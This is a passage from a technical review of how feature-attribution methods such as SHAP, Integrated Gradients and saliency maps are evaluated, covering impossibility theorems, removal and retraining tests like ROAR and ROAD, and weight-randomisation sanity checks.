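The experiments are better evidence. The researchers used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three sets of small images. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and took 20 test examples. To measure how a network responded to a feature, they moved the feature through 20 values, up to a tenth of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. They then checked how well the attributions predicted whether to raise or lower the feature, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it.

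SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect this is because the networks for tabular data were simpler, so the slope at the input was a better guide to how the output changed nearby.

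The recourse test was unfair to Integrated Gradients in treating a high positive score as advice to raise the feature. In a linear model with weight $w$, Integrated Gradients gives $w(x - x')$, which has the sign of $w$ only if the feature is above its baseline. For the tabular data, the researchers tried a baseline of zero, which after rescaling was each feature's average, and one with every feature at its minimum. The minimum generally worked better, perhaps partly because a feature can't be below its minimum. A careful user would divide the score by $x - x'$ before inferring direction. This sign problem can't fully explain the poor results, since those with the minimum baseline also often stayed near chance, and it doesn't affect the theorem, which covers every rule.

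Their remedy is to define the task precisely and then query the model. To learn whether a model responds to one feature, a user can try $n$ random values within $\delta$ and see whether the output changes. If the model ignores the feature, no query will show a change, so specificity is 1. Suppose the output never changes by more than $L$ per unit of input, and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change that matters. Then

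$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features moved together, and the researchers estimate that ten features require roughly 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%. That would be slow with a large model, but many questions concern only one feature and need few queries. Querying requires access to the model, which an applicant usually lacks.

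### Two copies of one feature

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem takes one trained model as given. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint, consider what happens when training could have produced several equally good models. They study rankings of features by their importance to a model as a whole, such as the average size of their SHAP scores over a dataset. They define three properties:

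- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- It is stable if it is the same for all the models.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

This last property has nothing to do with the completeness axiom, which is about what the scores add up to.

Suppose a dataset records each applicant's income twice, as $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two training runs produce the models $f = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $g = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$. Because $x_1 = x_2$ for every applicant, the models give the same outputs, and no test of accuracy can tell them apart. For an applicant with an income of 1, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 0.9 and 0.1 for $f$, and 0.1 and 0.9 for $g$. Both pairs add up to 1, as the completeness axiom requires. A complete ranking, which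 has no ties, must put one copy first, and a stable ranking must put the same copy first for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore unfaithful to one of the models, because $f$ relies more on $x_1$ and $g$ relies more on $x_2$.

The general proof applies the same argument to any pair of correlated features that equally good models rank in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues call the existence of such models the Rashomon property and summarise the theorem as "pick two" of the three properties. Their definition of faithfulness does not support that summary, because a ranking faithful to both $f$ and $g$ would have to put $x_1$ above $x_2$ and $x_2$ above $x_1$. No stable ranking can do this, whether or not it is complete. The summary holds only under a weaker definition, in which a faithful ranking may not reverse the model's order but may contain a tie.

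The remedy Caraker and colleagues propose, DASH, needs the weaker definition. It averages SHAP importances over, for instance, 25 separately trained models and reports ties between features it can't separate. A tie is correct for someone asking which information predicts repayment, but wrong about $f$, which relies nine times as much on $x_1$. They acknowledge that DASH describes what a class of models learns rather than what any one model learns. A lender with a single saved model can explain that model, whose ranking changes only if the lender retrains it.

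Experiments are needed to show whether equally good models actually rank two features in opposite orders. The researchers found rankings that changed between training runs in 68% of 77 public datasets. They found none in a set of Lending Club loans, where the correlated features clearly differed in importance, so correlation alone is not enough to make rankings change.

Caraker and colleagues also checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formally written proof. The check showed that the conclusions follow from the definitions and assumptions as written, and it exposed two contradictions in an earlier set of assumptions. But the central theorem assumes the Rashomon property, so the check does not show that any real class of models has it. A valid proof also does not show that every condition in the theorem is necessary, and the requirement of completeness is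 redundant.

The numerical results depend on up to 16 further assumptions, some of them idealised. For boosted trees, which are sequences of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, the theory predicts that the favoured feature in a group with correlation 0.9 appears in 5.26 times as many splits as the others. The researchers measured a ratio of 1.30 for trees three levels deep. Lean can confirm the algebra behind 5.26, but not that the assumptions hold for actual trees. The preprint also describes a bound on the variance of DASH's averages as derived in one place and assumed in another.

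### Attributions as local approximations

As Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), the follow-up work that Krishna and colleagues cite, eight attribution methods solve versions of one problem. Each makes random changes $\xi$ to the input $x$ and looks for the linear function $g$ that best matches the model $f$ on the results:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x, \xi)\big]$$

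The methods differ in how they change the input, which defines a neighbourhood of it, and in the penalty $\ell$ for a poor match. C-LIME is a variant of LIME that adds noise to numerical features, and occlusion scores features by removing them one at a time.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Input plus vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus normally distributed noise | Slopes |
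| C-LIME | Input plus normally distributed noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Input multiplied by a number close to 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients (zero baseline) | Input multiplied by a number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Features deleted at random, with LIME's weights | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Features deleted at random, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Outputs |

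For Integrated Gradients, the equivalence follows because the mean is the constant that minimises the average squared difference from a set of values. The linear function that best matches the model's slopes between zero and the input therefore has their average as its own slope. Integrated Gradients multiplies that average by the feature's value.

Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d$ be the largest error that even the best linear function makes over all inputs. However well a linear explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is always another where its largest error is at least $d$. To prove this, they pick an input where the explanation is wrong by at least $d$, which must exist by the definition of $d$, and build a neighbourhood that contains it. Bilodeau and colleagues' result is stronger because the failure they construct is in the range the user asked about.

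Han and colleagues propose choosing a method that returns the model's weights when the model is linear. With continuous features, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights, so the researchers recommend these three for continuous data. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, which is why missed payments came first in one ranking of the earlier loan example and open loans came first in the other. The researchers recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion for features that are only present or absent, and advise designing a new method for features with several discrete values.

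This criterion assumes that the user wants the weights. The auditor in the loan example wants the products, so the recommendation for continuous data is wrong for that auditor.

The same paper shows how easily a test can favour one group of methods. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, then altered the features that each method had ranked lowest. If a method ranks features well, this should barely change the output. When they set the features to zero, the five methods that delete or rescale features did best. When they added noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best, even though the network and the explanations were the same.

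### Known structure and other uses

Trained networks are not arbitrary functions, and a user who knows something about a model's shape can learn more from its attribution scores. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study how much the user has to know. They start with the set of functions the model could be, given its output at the input being explained. An explanation rules out every function that would have received a different explanation. They call it informative if the remaining functions form a less complex set than the original one, where complexity is roughly the ability to fit random labels.

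By this definition, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. Gradients are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, but they become informative if its slopes and curvature are also known to be small. For example, suppose the slope at the input is 2 and the user knows that it changes by at most 1 per unit. Then raising the feature by one unit must increase the output by at least 1.5. Without the limit on curvature, the output could start falling almost immediately.

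Appealing to a model's structure therefore works only if someone knows that structure, which the scores don't reveal. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose how simple or robust a model is, or attest that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Disclosing a limit on how steep the model can be would not be enough. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds under such a limit, although the same limit makes direct queries reliable.

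Günther and colleagues go too far in calling explanations without such assurances "meaningless". A gradient gives the exact slope at the input even when it doesn't narrow down how the function behaves elsewhere, and sometimes the user only wants the slope.

Attributions can also serve purposes that none of these theorems address. For example, completeness and linearity give exactly one way to divide an additive model's output among its terms, and it is a reasonable one. If the model has interactions, the division depends on further conventions, but it may still be useful to people who agree on them.

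Debugging requires less of an attribution method. A developer can treat the scores as suggestions and check each one against the data, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with "Posting", so the method only has to be right often enough to make the checking worthwhile. No theorem here establishes how often a method is right for trained networks, so that has to be measured by experiment.

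## Tests that remove parts of the input

The most common experiment is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly, while removing the lowest-ranked features should barely change it. Anyone who can run the model can run this test, and the result doesn't depend on what people find convincing. But the result can be scored in several ways, and the choice of score can change which explanation does better.

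### How removal becomes a score

Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to the label it chose for the input $x$. A rationale $R$ is a selected set of features offered as the reason for the output, often those with the highest attribution scores. Write $x_{\setminus R}$ for the input without the rationale and $x_R$ for the rationale alone. Jay DeYoung and others proposed two scores for rationales in text:

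$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R)$$

Comprehensiveness is high when removing the rationale greatly lowers the output. Sufficiency is low when the rationale alone gives nearly the original output, so a lower sufficiency score is better, despite the name.

Suppose a model gives the review "Hardly a dull moment. Superb!" a 0.9 probability of being positive. Removing "hardly" lowers the output to 0.3, because "a dull moment" then counts against the film, but "hardly" on its own gets only 0.4 because it isn't praise. Removing "superb" lowers the output only to 0.8, because the rest of the review is still favourable, and "superb" on its own gets 0.85.

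| Rationale | Output without it | Output with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "hardly" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B: "superb" | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

"Hardly" scores better on comprehensiveness and "superb" scores better on sufficiency, and both results describe the model correctly. The OR and AND models are the extreme cases. In the OR model, a single word scores 0 on both measures, which is the best possible sufficiency and the worst possible comprehensiveness. In the AND model, it scores 1 on both, which is the best possible comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency.

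Both formulas depend on how many features the rationale contains. To avoid picking one length, researchers often remove features one at a time, highest score first, and plot the output after each step. This is a deletion curve. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop along it. If $r_1, \dots, r_N$ is the order of removal, then

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big[ s(x) - s(x_{\setminus \{r_1, \dots, r_k\}}) \big]$$

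An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred input and puts the features back, again highest score first, so a good ranking should restore the output quickly. Terminology varies. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses "comprehensiveness" for the AOPC when the highest-scored features are removed first and "sufficiency" when the lowest-scored are removed first.

These tests use only the order of the scores. Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and others introduced, also tests their size. Let $I$ be a random change subtracted from the input and $\phi_i$ the score of feature $i$. Then

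$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I \Big[ \Big( \sum_i \phi_i I_i - \big[ s(x) - s(x - I) \big] \Big)^2 \Big]$$

The sum is the drop that the scores predict, and the square bracket is the actual drop. If each feature is either present or absent and each change removes one feature, the attribution with zero infidelity is the list of drops from removing each feature alone. In this case, Integrated Gradients' scores of 0.5 and 0.5 have an infidelity of 0.25 for both OR and AND.

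### Strange inputs

A low output after removal may mean that the model lost something it relied on, or that it handles the damaged input badly only because that input is out-of-distribution (unlike the training examples). The 0.4 for "hardly" could reflect how the model treats one-word reviews more than the word's effect in the full sentence.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their image classifier, ResNet-50, had an accuracy of 76.68% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the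 original network had not been trained to use it in that form. Because removing random pixels also caused a steep drop in accuracy, a steep deletion curve alone is not evidence that an explanation method has ranked the pixels well.

Comparing each ranking with random removal helps only partly. Random removal deletes scattered pixels, whereas following an attribution's ranking may delete one solid patch, and one kind of deletion can affect a network's output much more than the other. A ranking could therefore beat random removal only because it produces more unusual images.

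The objection also applies to LIME and SHAP, which compute their scores from inputs with missing features. Sarpong and Commey note that averaging over the values that are likely given the remaining features would keep the inputs realistic, but requires estimating which values are likely. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) take this estimate from the language model, averaging over every token that could fill the gap.

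### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They compute an attribution for every training and test picture, replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the damaged pictures. The better the ranking, the further the new network's accuracy should fall. Because the new network was trained on pictures with this kind of damage, unfamiliarity with the damage no longer explains the fall.

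The team tested 18 attribution methods, including variants, on three collections of photographs and trained five networks on each damaged dataset. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and a gradient variant called Guided Backprop did worse than random removal at every level of removal, and no better than an edge detector that ignores the network. SmoothGrad was no improvement, but two of its variants did far better than random removal: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

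These results are about the retrained networks, which are not the network that the attributions explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. That inference is reasonable for a large drop, but a small drop says much less, and their own check on artificial data shows why. Each example had 16 features, generated as

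$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

The label depends only on whether $z$ is positive, $\eta$ is noise shared by all features, and $\epsilon$ is separate noise for each feature. Only four entries of $a$ are non-zero, so only four features contain information about the label. The researchers removed the other 12 first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they count as a failure of the ordinary deletion test. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they started removing the four informative features.

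However, a least-squares model, the kind they used, generally gives those 12 features non-zero weights, because a feature that contains only noise is useful for subtracting the same noise from the others. Removing the 12 harmed the original model because it used them, while the retrained model could cancel the noise with the four features it had left. ROAR correctly found where the information about the label was, but the ordinary deletion test more accurately measured faithfulness to the original model.

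Redundancy causes a related problem. Suppose a model classifies "The movie is great. I really liked it." by the word "great", and an attribution correctly reports this. Once "great" is removed, a retrained model can use "liked" instead, so accuracy stays high and the correct attribution gets no credit. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore recompute the attribution on each retrained model before masking more words, so they mask "liked" next. They call this procedure Recursive ROAR and score an attribution by the area between its accuracy curve and the curve for random masking, which itself scores zero. They express this area as a percentage of what it would be if accuracy fell at once to its level with everything masked.

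They applied it to eight text datasets with two kinds of network, an LSTM and RoBERTa, a more recent language model related to BERT. These are some of the results:

| Dataset and network | Plain gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB), LSTM | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| Film reviews (IMDB), RoBERTa | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI), LSTM | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
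| Sentence pairs (SNLI), RoBERTa | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Synthetic task (bAbI-2), RoBERTa | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |

On the sentence pairs, Integrated Gradients was the best of the three methods for RoBERTa but worse than random masking for the LSTM. Madsen and colleagues conclude that they can't recommend one method in general. They also found that Integrated Gradients was rarely worth the extra computation, since it needs about 50 times as much as the plain gradient.

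Retraining can also leak the correct label. The attributions explain that label, so masking the words they rank highest may remove "bad" from negative reviews and leave it in positive ones. A retrained model can then learn that a review still containing "bad" is positive. On one synthetic dataset, RoBERTa's accuracy rose slightly as more words were masked. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can only make a method look less faithful than it is. But leakage may lower some methods' scores more than others', which would distort the comparison.

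Recursive ROAR moves even further from the model that a user wants explained. With steps of 10%, the order of removal can combine attributions from ten different networks, only one of them the original. Madsen and colleagues accept that they are evaluating methods for an architecture and a task, not for a specific trained model. Such an evaluation is useful to someone choosing a method before training, but of limited help to an auditor with one finished model.

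The number of training runs is another obstacle. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, a 2019 paper, compares eight methods at five levels with three repetitions, which requires 120 training runs. This was too many for ImageNet, so the paper reports ROAR results only for CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images.

### Filling the gaps in a picture

The shape of the removed region can also reveal the correct label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good attribution highlights the object, so the test greys it out. A retrained network can then predict the label from the position of the grey patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score.

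They describe the leak with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels and $x'$ the damaged picture. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The test is supposed to measure $I(x'; C \mid M)$, the information that the remaining pixels add once the mask is known. If the removed pixels have a recognisable colour, the network can infer the mask from the picture, so $I(M; C \mid x')$ is zero. The result then also includes all of $I(M; C)$, the information that the mask gives about the class.

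Their remedy is ROAD (Remove and Debias), which fills the removed pixels with values estimated from the surrounding ones, plus some noise, to make the mask hard to recognise. Rong and colleagues found that retraining then made no significant difference to the results. Skipping retraining reduces computation by up to 99% and means that the original model is tested. In earlier tests, removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first had often produced contradictory rankings of the methods. With ROAD, the two rankings were much more consistent.

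Tests that agree can still share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and ROAD. Such a bias is plausible because neighbouring pixels predict a single missing pixel better than a whole missing region. Removing a solid region will then lower accuracy more than removing the same number of scattered pixels, even if the original network relied on the scattered ones. Hooker and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which did best in their comparison, seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more widely spread pixels.

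### Training the model to accept masked text

Another response is to make masked inputs familiar to the model that people will use. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) change only the last stage of training, in which a general language model learns a specific task. They leave half the examples in each batch intact and, in the other half, replace a random share of the tokens, from none to all, with mask tokens.

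They tried this with RoBERTa on 16 datasets and found no overall loss of accuracy on intact text, though training took somewhat longer and sometimes failed to converge on two synthetic tasks. With every token masked, a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Models with ordinary training did worse than that, while those trained on masked text roughly matched it. The researchers also used a statistical test to compare each model's internal activations on masked inputs with those on randomly masked validation data. Only the models trained on masked text passed consistently. The test can detect unusual inputs, but passing it doesn't prove that there are none.

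After reducing the strangeness, they masked the top-ranked tokens step by step, recomputing the attribution each time as in Recursive ROAR but without retraining. On single sentences from film reviews, the plain gradient scored 40, Integrated Gradients 106 and leave-one-out, which is occlusion with a mask token, 171. Gradient times input scored −12, which is worse than random masking. All of these except the plain gradient are the versions that distinguish words for the label from words against it. Scores above 100 are possible because removing only the words that support a label can push the model towards the opposite one, which lowers accuracy more than removing every word.

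Beam search, which looks directly for the masking order that does the most damage, got the highest score, 187. Madsen and colleagues expected methods that mask tokens to do well because their models can handle masks. But a test that masks tokens also favours such methods, much as in Han and colleagues' experiment with zeros and noise, so the high score is not a reason to use beam search to divide the output among the words.

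The approach also requires control over training, so an auditor who receives a finished model can't apply it. A company that tests a specially trained copy but deploys the ordinary model has the same problem as with ROAR, because the tested model is not the one in use. Madsen and colleagues developed the approach for masked language models such as RoBERTa, and say that supporting masks is probably harder in models that generate text one token at a time.

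### Comparing scores between models

Even a perfect attribution can score differently on different models. Edin and colleagues show this with two additive models of four features, where each feature's true contribution is simply its weight:

| Weights, largest first | Drops as features go | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 |

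Both attributions are exactly right, but the second model scores higher because it relies on fewer features. Interactions between features also affect the best possible AOPC, which was 0.6 for a model built from OR pairs and 0.925 for the same model with AND pairs. Language models differ in this way too. On one dataset, the best possible AOPC averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the other. The researchers found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared AOPC across models.

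They propose to rescale the score by the lowest and highest values that any order of removal achieves for the same model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

(An equation in the paper subtracts the maximum in the numerator, which would give the best order a score of zero, but the paper's algorithm subtracts the minimum.) Both additive models now score 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, and 12 words have 479 million possible orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial orders.

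Rescaling changed which models ranked as most faithful in the experiments, so claims that a certain kind of training makes models easier to explain faithfully should be rechecked. Rescaling matters less when choosing between two explanations of one output. Both have the same limits, so the better one stays better, although averages over many inputs can change. Rescaling also doesn't answer the out-of-distribution objection, because the limits come from the same damaged inputs, and the removal order with the highest AOPC may be the one that confuses the model most.

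### Whether faithfulness is incompletely specified

Repairing the inputs would not be enough to make the tests agree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a model of four features that are either present or absent. With all four present, the score is 20, which one can read as a probability after dividing by 20. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. Keeping only two features gives a score of 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. They compare three attributions, using the two highest-scored features as the rationale:

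| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each test ranks a different attribution first, so any two tests put at least one pair of attributions in opposite orders. Unusual inputs can't explain the disagreement, because every combination of features is a legitimate input to this model. The model also isn't especially erratic, since removing a feature never raises its score. Because the example is constructed, it doesn't show how often such reversals occur with trained networks.

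Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness test by three choices: which inputs to compare with the original, which model response is favourable, and how to combine the results. Comprehensiveness uses the input without the rationale, and a large drop in the model's output is favourable. Sufficiency uses the rationale alone, and a high output is favourable. Each makes a single comparison, so there is nothing to combine. Infidelity uses many changed inputs, a small prediction error is favourable, and the errors are averaged. The researchers fit eight existing tests into this scheme.

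They conclude that the requirement of faithfulness is itself incomplete, because it demands that an explanation be accurate without specifying what the explanation is supposed to mean. Someone who offers "superb" as a rationale may mean that the output depended on the word or that the word alone would have been enough. Only the second claim is true in the example above, and better measurement would not reveal which one the speaker meant. Jacovi and Goldberg had already called the requirement "vague and incomplete" in a later paper of their own.

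This argument is convincing for the conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but the researchers' case that all eight tests share one understanding of faithfulness is weaker. Their scheme includes only tests that judge an explanation by the model's outputs on the original and changed inputs, so it leaves out ROAR and any test of the model's internal computation. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe that computation has a different concept of faithfulness, which the selection of tests excludes. Shanklin and colleagues do limit their conclusion to the kinds of tests they studied.

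Some disagreements are also ordinary measurement problems. Suppose two researchers compute comprehensiveness for the same pixels, and both want to know whether the output depended on them. One replaces the pixels with grey, and the other uses values estimated from the surroundings. If their results differ because the grey patch itself changed the network's output, a better way of removing pixels might help, but a clearer statement of the claim won't. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement belongs to the claim or to its measurement.

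Whether a list of scores is faithful also depends on who supplies the claim it leaves unstated. If the method's definition supplies it, an exactly computed Shapley value is automatically correct about a feature's average contribution, and only approximation errors remain to be tested. If readers supply their own claims, the same scores can be faithful for the auditor in the earlier loan example and unfaithful for the applicant. The problem therefore lies at least as much in the explanation's lack of a stated claim as in the requirement of faithfulness.

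Shanklin and colleagues would base the choice of comparison on the setting, and they try this on the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants. The notice's purpose supports comparing the applicant with someone who barely qualified, but it doesn't determine how to rank factors that lower the applicant's chances only in combination.

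## Tests that alter the model or repeat the explanation

Removal tests change the input and leave the model alone. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead kept the image the same, replaced the network's learned weights with random ones and checked whether the explanation changed. If a heat map looks the same for both networks, a developer can't use it to find out what the trained network learned.

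### Randomising the weights or the labels

Their first test randomises the weights step by step.

1. Compute the explanation of a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the explanation again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new explanation is to the original.

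The researchers also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact. Their largest network, Inception v3, classified ImageNet photographs, and they randomised it in 17 steps. The smaller networks classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and small pictures of clothing.

The other test randomises the training data. The researchers shuffled the labels, so that a picture's label was unrelated to its content, and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new pictures. The researchers then compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If heat maps of CT scans stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they couldn't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

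Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between two maps in four ways. They computed the Spearman rank correlation of the scores twice, once with their signs and once without. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and compared the directions of the edges in the two maps.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM adds up the feature maps in a network's last convolutional layer, weighting each by its gradient. Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU unit, failed. Its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by Guided Backprop's, also failed. With shuffled labels, Guided Backprop's maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

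Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several steps of randomisation. SSIM and the correlation that ignored signs remained high, but the correlation that included signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Multiplication by the pixel value explains this pattern. Take a linear model of four pixels, two black ones with the value 0 and two white ones with the value 1:

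| | Black | Black | White | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 3 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Random weights | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is −1 with signs and 0.78 without. Another random draw is equally likely to restore the original signs, so the correlation with signs averages zero over many draws. Without signs, the correlation stays high because the black pixels always rank last.

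The outline survives in correctly computed scores because, when black is the baseline, a black pixel contributes nothing, whatever its weight. It is not evidence that the network has learned to recognise the bird. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst looking at such a map could mistake a network trained on random labels for a properly trained one. They also found that an edge detector, which ignores the network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some of the heat maps.

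### Objections to the checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that Guided Backprop may have failed the sanity checks because of the images used. An MNIST digit is the only object in its image, so a random network may respond to it, and a trained network should too. The two maps can therefore match even if both are correct. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they contain one centred object.

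Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the network has to pick out one of several objects. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some images of digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. In another, they combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and took the label from the one that belonged to a certain group of classes. Guided Backprop highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for the trained network differed from its maps for a random one. The plain gradient did the same, so they see no reason in these checks to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backprop.

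These experiments refute the claim that Guided Backprop is insensitive to the weights in general, but they don't show that ordinary heat maps reflect training. If a trained network and a random one produce the same map for a photograph, that map contains no information about training, whether the cause is the method or the photograph. Yona and Greenfeld also rely on example maps to show the differences, although Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging maps by eye.

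Sundararajan and Taly, who helped create Integrated Gradients, replied that the method passes the test if one keeps the signs of its attributions, according to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022).

Binder and colleagues' own objections concern noise and the order of randomisation. SSIM includes this factor, where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant:

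$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

It equals 1 for identical maps, but about 0.01 for two maps of unrelated random numbers when each has a variance of 0.05 and $C = 0.001$, because their covariance is about zero. A method that returned fresh random numbers every time would therefore get an excellent result. The plain gradient may succeed partly for this reason, since gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise.

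Randomising from the top layer down is a problem because the lower layers keep their trained weights. If the output of those layers doesn't depend on a pixel, the model's output can't either, whatever the weights above them, so a faithful map must give that pixel a low score both before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose random weights combine two groups with the same number of activations, and the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. When the large group's total contribution is positive, the small group's has at most about a 3% chance of matching it.

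Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, the network's outputs for the 1,000 ImageNet classes stayed correlated with the original ones, so an explanation that changed completely would have been wrong.

Binder and colleagues began their study because randomisation and removal tests disagreed. They blurred the regions that each method ranked highest in 1,000 ImageNet pictures. On this test, the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did much worse than Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output's score back through the network layer by layer. But Guided Backprop and LRP did poorly under randomisation.

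Binder and several of his co-authors had helped develop LRP. Their arguments about noise and layer order are sound regardless, but the blurring result only weakly supports Guided Backprop. In a photograph of one object, a map that just outlines the object can score well on a removal test even if it doesn't depend on the network. Hooker and colleagues had found that Guided Backprop did no better than an edge detector after retraining.

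Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether an explanation responds to the model's weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass. This fits the evidence well, because noisy maps and maps that rightly stay the same could distort a ranking.

### Two revised tests

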